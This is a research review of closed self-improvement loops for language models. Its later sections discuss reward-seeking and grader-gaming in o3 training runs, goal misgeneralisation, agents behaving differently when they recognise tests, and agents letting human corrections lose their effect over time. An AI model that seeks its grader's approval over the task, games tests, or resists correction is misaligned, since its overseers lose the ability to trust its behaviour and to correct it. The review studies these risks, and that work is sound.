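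Researchers ran Absolute Zero's published method on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds and measured the learnable information in each round's tasks, in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 49 | 146 |
| 2 | 77 | 49 | 156 |
| 3 | 459 | 49 | 149 |
| 4 | 460 | 163 | 157 |
| 5 | 77 | 50 | 45 |
| 6 | 77 | 178 | 45 |
| 7 | 462 | 181 | 152 |
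| 8 | 77 | 183 | 152 |
| 9 | 474 | 49 | 160 |

The solver's average reward ended higher than it started for all three kinds of task, but the learnable information did not grow steadily. Abduction is the clearest case of tasks becoming too easy. The solver's reward on abduction tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the proposer's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. Under Absolute Zero's scoring rules, the solver's rewards correspond to about 43 and 96 per cent correct answers, if all its answers were in the required format. A solver that is nearly always right has little left to learn from such tasks, whether it has improved or the proposer has made them simpler.

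The experiment shows that rising rewards are a poor sign of continued learning, but it is weaker evidence of a plateau. The induction tasks of the last round contained six times as much learnable information as those of the first. The figures also jump between two levels instead of changing gradually, which may be partly due to how they were measured. The method trains a model on the tasks for several passes and takes the figure from the pass with the best overall compression, so a slight change in the data could change which pass is used and greatly shift the result. The experiment also used a single small model and tracked rewards and information instead of scores on independent tests.

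### Three remedies

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three changes to the design of such systems. One is to ensure that tasks are easier to set and check than to solve, and that this gap widens as the solver improves. For example, a proposer can multiply two primes and ask the solver to find them. The solver soon has nothing left to learn from small primes and never succeeds with primes of several hundred digits, so the primes have to grow at the right pace. The solver's progress must also improve the proposer and verifier. For instance, the improved solver could write a good program, and the proposer could work backwards to a question that the program answers.

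The model and the time it has for each answer should also grow. A model of fixed size eventually cannot represent the new patterns in its data, and a fixed time limit may make it fail by cutting its reasoning short. But size alone is not enough. In another of their experiments, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information. As the solver grew, though, the amount it extracted from the same tasks first rose and then fell. They suggest that the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning their structure.

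Finally, the system should look for outside information where the solver keeps making mistakes, and turn that information into new tasks. A closed system could adopt the other two remedies if it had enough computing power, but it could adopt this one only by searching a library its designers had stored beforehand. Liu, Qi and colleagues did not test the three remedies together. They acknowledge that widening the gap between checking and solving currently works only where answers are easy to check, and that learnable information is not always useful for the task.

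### Bringing in documents

SCOPE applies the idea of a gap between setter and solver to articles from the English Wikipedia. A Challenger reads an article, searches for related material and writes a task, which may ask for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. A Judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same source and lists criteria for a good answer, such as mentioning a particular date or sum of money. The Solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets half of the criteria on average.

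Kwan and colleagues express the condition for learning as

I(G; d | q) > 0

where G is the list of criteria, d the document and q the task. The criteria must depend on the document in ways that the task does not give away. Once the Solver has learned to find details of a certain kind, tasks that ask for them teach it little more, so the Challenger has to find new ones.

After three rounds, the scores of all three models tested had risen by 5.4 to 10.4 points. The researchers compared these models with versions trained on about 9,000 prompts that people had collected.

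| Model | Before training | Collected prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

Further tests on Qwen3-8B fit the explanation that Liu, Qi and colleagues give for plateaus. When Kwan and colleagues froze the Challenger after the first round, the Solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both kept learning. By the end, the Solver met 71 per cent of the criteria, so the tasks had become too easy.

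Two other safeguards were essential. Without a check that tasks related to their documents, the Challenger wrote generic ones, and the final score was 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's. The score fell to 32.8 without a penalty for long answers, which the Judge tended to favour.

Writing good criteria mattered more than applying them. Using a smaller model to grade made little difference, but using one to write the criteria lowered the score by 2.8 points, often because the criteria left out facts specific to the document. Yu and colleagues also found that written criteria make judges harder to mislead. In 150 examples where length, formatting or a confident tone might sway a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better answer 36 per cent of the time without written criteria and 75 per cent with them. Even the best judge they tested reached only 84 per cent, which leaves many errors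 that a trained solver could exploit.

SCOPE shows the value of rich starting material, but it does not show that a self-improving system needs a continuing supply of new material from the outside world. Its designers could store the same articles and search tool inside the system before starting, and the run would then be closed in Schaul's sense. It would still be open in the sense used by Li and colleagues, because the articles contain information that the model's parameters lack.

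Part of the benefit came from using that material better. On questions that require facts from several articles, replacing the first-round model's searches with the third-round model's added 3.6 points, while replacing only the answer-writing added 0.9. Starting material also affects which tasks a model generates. Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent questions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. The most varied set produced without examples had the equivalent of 12 kinds, while prompts that drew on a whole collection of human-written tasks produced the equivalent of 29.

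Other work on self-improvement also uses the word "closed" loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a "closed-loop lifecycle" that may include teacher models, outside verifiers and new web pages. The paper requires only that the process run without continuous human supervision, which makes it autonomous but not necessarily closed.

### Whether closed systems must stall

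An argument that closed systems must stall would have to cover every learning method and every possible starting point. The data-processing inequality does this for facts about the world that the starting material does not determine. Finite memory also sets a limit, because a program with a fixed number of possible states can only improve a finite number of times. But this limit applies equally to a program that receives new data from outside every day, and Schaul assumes that memory can grow. Neither argument implies that a language model will stop improving after three rounds of practice.

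The failures in these experiments often had more immediate causes than a lack of information. SPIRAL's correction for the advantages of each role turned a collapse into an improvement without adding any facts about the world, so a lack of information cannot have caused that collapse. SCOPE kept improving for longer on the same documents when its Challenger was allowed to continue learning. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on its own kinds of task, while the larger models were still improving after 200 steps.

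Liu, Qi and colleagues go further and argue that a loop without outside interaction is limited by the information already in the system. This is right for facts, but the argument is much weaker for programs, because they themselves say that self-play can turn what looks like noise to the model into something learnable. It is not known whether a proposer can keep finding tasks that do this. Repairs that extend progress for a few rounds do not guarantee that the next failure can be repaired, and none of these experiments shows a language model improving indefinitely on its own tasks.

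The evidence also comes mainly from small models, short runs and subjects with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish, so the evidence may leave out the most advanced systems. A more direct test would give three copies of one system the same computing power and run them long past their first plateau. One copy would have no library, another a fixed library, and the third a library that kept growing. If the copy with the growing library kept a lasting lead over the one with the fixed library on tasks that do not depend on recent facts, that would suggest closure itself was limiting the system.

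## Whether self-contained training can produce safe general competence

What an agent would do if it could act more widely hardly matters for a chess program, which can only make chess moves, but it matters a great deal for the agent Schaul has in mind, which would reason and act through language on almost any subject. An observer might want such an agent to perform well, have a goal that matches the observer's standard, and behave safely once its actions affect the world. A "goal" here is whatever the agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change, and the word implies nothing about feelings.

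A warehouse robot trained in a simulator where every destination has a blue floor may deliver every simulated parcel even though its only goal is to reach blue floors. Another robot may have the right goal and still injure someone because its simulated warehouse had no people in it. A robot with the wrong goal may do no harm if it is too slow and light to hurt anyone.

Schaul's three conditions concern only performance. An agent that meets them should score well, but the conditions don't determine which goal it pursues in doing so, or how it behaves in situations that training left out. In his abstract, Schaul lists gradual misalignment, along with time, as a limit on Socratic learning. He also takes the execution of Socrates for "corrupting the youth" as a hint that Socratic learning may depart from what outsiders intend.

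"Any desired capability" may include acting safely. If so, the feedback would have to rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, and the agent's experience would have to include dangerous situations. Schaul's observer measures performance by watching the agent inside the system or by testing a copy, both in surroundings that people control. To conclude from a perfect score that the agent will act safely elsewhere, the observer still has to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, and then infer what an agent with that goal would do in a world it has never encountered.

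### The case for a sealed system

Training inside a sealed system has safety advantages. A simulated fire injures nobody, and the designers can restore the building afterwards, so they can let an agent make mistakes that they could never permit in a hospital or a power station.

Designers can also repeat a run exactly, because nothing enters from outside and the starting material and random numbers determine everything that follows. If they notice bad behaviour late in training, they can replay the run to find out when it began, then change one reward and compare the results. They could not do this with an agent that had spent a year learning from strangers on the internet, because those people would not behave the same way again. Designers can also put thousands of copies of the agent into the same situation. If an agent does something dangerous in one test out of a thousand, 3,000 independent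 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it at least once.

Schaul's language games would make such a system easier to inspect. He suggests showing the designers which games the agent is playing, with a readable description and a learning curve for each, and letting them adjust the mix. They would then notice if, for example, a bluffing game began to take up half of the training. They could hardly learn as much by inspecting the agent's billions of parameters.

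Designers can also limit what an agent knows. In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in simulated worlds without any knowledge of computers, so that they could not suspect they were in a simulation. The designers would watch how the agents treated one another, especially when one had power over the rest, and continue developing only the designs that produced altruistic agents. The agents would have no reason to fake good behaviour for their makers, because they would not know their makers existed.

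This proposal works better for agents that learn from scratch than for agents that start with text. A language model trained on internet text has learned about simulations, tests and training. Its designers could remove that material from the training data, but language models are useful largely because their training data is broad, and a model without any knowledge of computers could not write software. Limiting a model's knowledge therefore reduces the general competence that Schaul hopes for.

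*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that communicates with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator rewards it for useful answers, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent aims only at the current episode's reward, so anything it causes outside the room comes too late to earn it anything. An agent that planned over years could gain from persuading the operator to do it a favour after leaving, but this agent has no such incentive.

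The agent still has to learn that its rewards do not depend on events outside the room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter make it prefer explanations that need little memory, and they assume that a model of the room alone takes less memory than one that includes the outside world. They prove that the agent eventually has no incentive to influence the outside world, and that it does at least as well as the human mentor who guides its exploration. The result describes the agent's long-run behaviour, and this idealised agent would need far too much computing power to build.

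Their agent is not closed in Schaul's sense, because a person supplies the rewards. The room mainly stops effects from getting out, while Schaul's closure also stops information from getting in. Almost all the safety advantages come from containing effects. A simulated fire is harmless because it cannot spread to a real building, and that remains true if the simulator receives daily weather reports.

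### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

Feedback that is always correct can still fail to determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a simple video game. An agent ran and jumped through a series of levels and was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right and often passed the coin on the way. Every reward in training had been correct, but collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always required the same behaviour.

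Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new surroundings but uses its abilities for a goal its designers did not intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives precise conditions for this risk. Let U be the designers' reward and Ũ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose training is ambiguous in this way, and in some new situation every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Then a training method that does not favour some fully capable agents over others may produce one that pursues Ũ in that situation.

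The two kinds of agent earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone cannot determine which one the method produces. This proves only that the method may produce the wrong agent. Real training methods are biased, for example towards behaviour that is easy to learn from the starting model, and these biases may favour the intended goal or work against it.

Wider coverage fixes the problem in the coin game. If the coin appears in random places, running to the right no longer reliably earns the reward. Schaul's second condition, read strictly, would require this, since the observer cares about levels with the coin elsewhere. Another rival goal, satisfying whatever does the grading, is much harder to exclude this way.

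Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training, two rules fit the labels perfectly: report whether the code is correct, or report what the engineer would say. The rules differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, this kind of training may produce an agent that follows the second rule. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible reward must follow the second rule, because reporting the truth would sometimes reduce its reward.

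| Situation | Agent that aims at the task | Agent that aims at the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|
| The grader judges correctly | Does the task | Does the task |
| The agent can fool the grader | Does the task | Fools the grader |
| Nothing grades the agent | Does the task | Unknown |

More training in situations like those in the first row can't distinguish the two agents, and training in the second row rewards the wrong one. The situation in the third row can never occur in training, however varied the closed system's tasks are, because any behaviour the reward applies to has been graded.

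The theorem does not apply if the evaluator is right everywhere, as a sound proof checker is when judging whether proofs are valid. An agent that aims only to satisfy such a checker still has to write valid proofs. The theorem also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so a method that examines how the agent reaches its answers might tell the two rules apart. A sealed system gives researchers time and copies of the agent to attempt this, but they would need a reliable way to read its reasoning from its internal activity.

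### Models that side with their grader

The agent that aims at approval is more than a theoretical possibility. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for it in language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, as the coin-game agent earned them without any notion of reward.

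Asking a model what it would do is a poor test, because the model may recognise the question as a test. In transcripts that the researchers selected as illustrations, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another took a stated grader preference for a trap. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on large numbers of synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If each copy then leans towards what it believes the grader rewards on the same task, the difference in their behaviour measures reward-seeking.

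They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model has explicitly promised to be honest and can complete its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
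|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in matters of no moral importance. They used conflicting preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties that did not grade the model, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any authority in the documents.

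Another experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

The results do not describe o3 as OpenAI released it, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions made the early model break promises much less often. The results also do not show that the models valued reward for its own sake, because the method does not distinguish this from seeking a grader's approval as a means to something else.

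The effect also did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on this model and found that the training had not made it side with the grader. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the findings about o3, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

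None of these models learned in a closed system, but they learned from a large amount of automatic grading, which a closed system would depend on entirely.

### Why broad training may favour reward-seeking

To widen coverage, Schaul would have an agent play as many different language games as possible. A program calculates a score at the end of each game, though the games may have nothing else in common. An agent can therefore use the strategy of working out what the scoring program rewards in all of them.

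*Physics of RL*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, turns this thought into a small mathematical model. Let p be the share of attempts in which an agent reasons about its grader, a the average reward of those attempts, and b the average reward of the rest. The agent's expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b

Reasoning about the grader may be rare at first but helpful, so that a is greater than b. Each time it helps, p rises a little. Meanwhile, the agent picks up local skills, habits that work in one environment, and these raise b. If b reaches a before p has risen much, reasoning about the grader loses its advantage while it is still rare.

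More environments change the race if reasoning about the grader carries over from one to another and local skills do not. Every environment then pushes p upwards, while the agent has to learn the local skills separately in each. In a simplified version of the model, with N environments and complete carry-over, the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader grows from p₀ to about

p = p₀/(1 − NKp₀)

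before the local skills catch up, where K stands for the total push from one environment. The formula holds only while p is small, but it shows how suddenly the change can come. Suppose that p₀ is one in a thousand and K is 10. With 50 environments, p only doubles, to 0.2 per cent. With 90 it reaches 1 per cent. At about 100 the denominator reaches zero, which means that reasoning about the grader takes over before the local skills can catch up.

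If p₀ were ten times smaller, the agent would need about ten times as many environments to reach that point. The simulations in *Physics of RL* follow a similar pattern. Enough variety can make reasoning about the grader dominant, however rare it is at the start, as long as it helps on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. Removing knowledge of graders from the starting material, as Cannell's proposal would, makes p₀ smaller and so allows more variety before reasoning about the grader becomes dominant. It offers complete protection only if the agent never discovers such reasoning by itself.

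The essay calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that every attempt is one of two kinds and that the two skills are independent. Some readers objected to the second assumption in particular. An agent that knows its grader wants good French still has to learn French, and if reasoning about the grader adds nothing to a skill the agent needs anyway, nothing in training would reinforce that reasoning. Abilities unrelated to pleasing a grader, such as arithmetic, also help in many environments, so variety may favour honest general skills just as much.

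Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, later provided a more formal treatment. It introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test whether variety favours reasoning about the grader.

If the reasoning in *Physics of RL* is right, Schaul's second condition can work against the first. Training on only a few games leaves gaps, like the ring positions in Go. Adding many more games closes the gaps but also strengthens whatever is rewarded in every game. This can distort the agent's goal without lowering its score, because an agent that seeks reward does well wherever the scoring is sound.

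One reply is that designers can make good traits general too. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, in subjects from health to engineering, and used a small number of them in reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation but without these conversations on most of more than 50 tests of good behaviour outside the training material. This shows that reinforcement learning can spread desirable traits widely, but it leaves unclear why the model behaves well, since a model that had learned what graders of ethical questions look for might improve on the same tests.

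Designers might also influence which motives an agent tries out. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward can evaluate only the motives that appear in the agent's attempts. This is the coverage condition applied to motives instead of actions. If an agent usually solves a problem to help the user, and rarely to satisfy the grader, success reinforces the first motive far more often. The starting model and the instructions it receives during training would then matter as much as the reward.

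Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training may favour, and says it is far from certain that any will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which designers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. A model that exploits the grader is then following its instructions, so training does not reward it for defying them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly helps but can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

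A reward-seeking agent might behave well when it isn't being graded, if it did what a good grader would have rewarded. Whether it would do this is an empirical question, and it can't be settled with results from graded tasks.

### Taking the world for a simulation

An agent with the right goal can still cause harm if it mistakes the real world for a simulation. If it has only ever acted in simulations, it has good reason to think that it is in another one. This risk is in addition to those from flaws in the simulator and traps that the simulator left out.

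Suppose an agent has been through a million episodes, all simulated. A standard rule for predicting from past frequencies gives a chance of about one in a million that the next one is real. The agent then notices something that is a thousand times more likely in the real world than in a simulation, such as a reply that only a person would write, and its estimate rises to about one in a thousand. It finds a shortcut that is worth one point but would do 500 points' worth of harm if the surroundings were real. The expected harm is half a point, so the agent takes the shortcut. It reasoned correctly and cares about real harm exactly as its designers wanted, but its past episodes were a bad guide to its present situation.

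Telling the agent when it has entered the real world may not help, because designers have to say the same thing in simulations to test how it behaves when it thinks its actions have consequences. An agent that has often heard this in simulations will learn to ignore it. A better method is to penalise simulated harm during training as severely as the observer would judge real harm, so that the agent avoids the shortcut whatever it believes about its surroundings. A closed system can include such penalties from the start. But the designers have to anticipate the harm, and the agent will pass up many shortcuts that would have been safe.

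The opposite mistake, believing the real world is a test with a grader watching, may keep an agent well behaved for as long as the belief lasts. But it also makes test results harder to interpret. If the clone in a copy-and-probe test can tell that it is being tested, its behavior is evidence only of what it does when somebody is checking. To learn what it does otherwise, an observer needs tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use, and these become harder to design as agents become more capable.

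All of this assumes that the simulation is sealed. Keeping it sealed is a separate engineering task, because an agent that writes and runs code may find an outside connection that its builders overlooked.

### Checking the agent opens the system

Uncertain goals and misleading tests both give designers a reason to monitor training and correct the agent. Because a closed system allows monitoring but not correction, the claim about closed systems concerns a kind of training that careful builders would avoid. Schaul acknowledges this when he briefly sets aside the assumption of closure. He expects people who build a superhuman system to keep checking it, and probably to intervene, throughout training instead of trusting that it will stay aligned.

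Designers might try to keep each run closed by making changes only between runs. They would train an agent, test a copy, and, if it failed, discard the agent and start again with a different set-up. The series would still be open, even though no single agent would receive a correction. Choosing one run out of a thousand conveys at most about ten bits of information, but redesigning the reward after each failure can convey much more.

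Testing a series of designs until one passes also selects for agents that pass the test, whether or not they are sound. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of producing a sound agent, and the test passes every sound agent and 5 per cent of unsound ones. Of a thousand designs, about 100 sound agents and 45 unsound ones would pass. Designers who stop at the first success would therefore have a 31 per cent chance of releasing an unsound agent, even though the test catches 95 per cent of unsound agents. A second test with the same error rate and independent errors would reduce this chance to about 2 per cent. But an agent that passed the first test by recognising it as a test would probably recognise the second as well.

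Correcting an agent during training has a similar weakness if the agent already seeks reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9 per cent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so changing a model's beliefs about its grader can greatly improve its behaviour. But correction may teach the model only what this grader rewards in this setting. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training could change a model's beliefs about the grader without removing its underlying tendency to seek reward.

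Long isolation could also make an agent harder to correct afterwards. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that tests of behaviour describe an agent only as it is now. An agent that can modify itself may behave well when tested and later lose the capacity to learn from correction. They call an agent teachable if new information from people can still alter its beliefs and decisions in a general way after any changes it is allowed to make to itself.

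In the simplest example from Wang and colleagues, an agent learns from task rewards and from human corrections. Corrections sometimes reduce its reward, so it gradually gives them less weight, even without any hostility towards people. It continues to improve at its task, and the procedure for handling corrections still runs, but each correction has less effect than the last. A correction can also fail when the agent fixes only the answer that somebody marked wrong and not the habit that produced it. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this weakening of corrections in a small artificial experiment and do not claim to have found it in systems that people use.

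One of their remedies is a test that measures how much a set of corrections changes an agent. This would suit a closed system, because designers could give the corrections to a clone and leave the original alone. For instance, they could tell the clone never to break a promise of confidentiality, and see whether it also became more careful with other kinds of promises. If successive clones responded less and less, the designers would know that the agent was becoming hard to correct, and could stop the run while correction still worked. Wang and colleagues also propose reserving part of the agent's capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up.

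A closed system can still allow oversight if it blocks the agent's effects on the outside, which keeps mistakes harmless, but lets in information so that people can correct the agent, much as the sealed room lets an operator hand out rewards. The agent could still affect the outside through its overseers, who read what it writes and then leave. The room ends the episode when the door opens, but this solves the problem only for an agent whose objective doesn't extend beyond the current episode. An agent trained on projects lasting months would have something to gain from influencing its overseers.

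To become generally competent, an agent eventually needs more access to the outside world, because much of what people want from it depends on facts that no closed system contains. Builders can delay this access until the agent has passed every test they can devise, then extend it in steps small enough to reverse. At each step, they would be relying on evidence gathered at the previous one, when the agent could do less.
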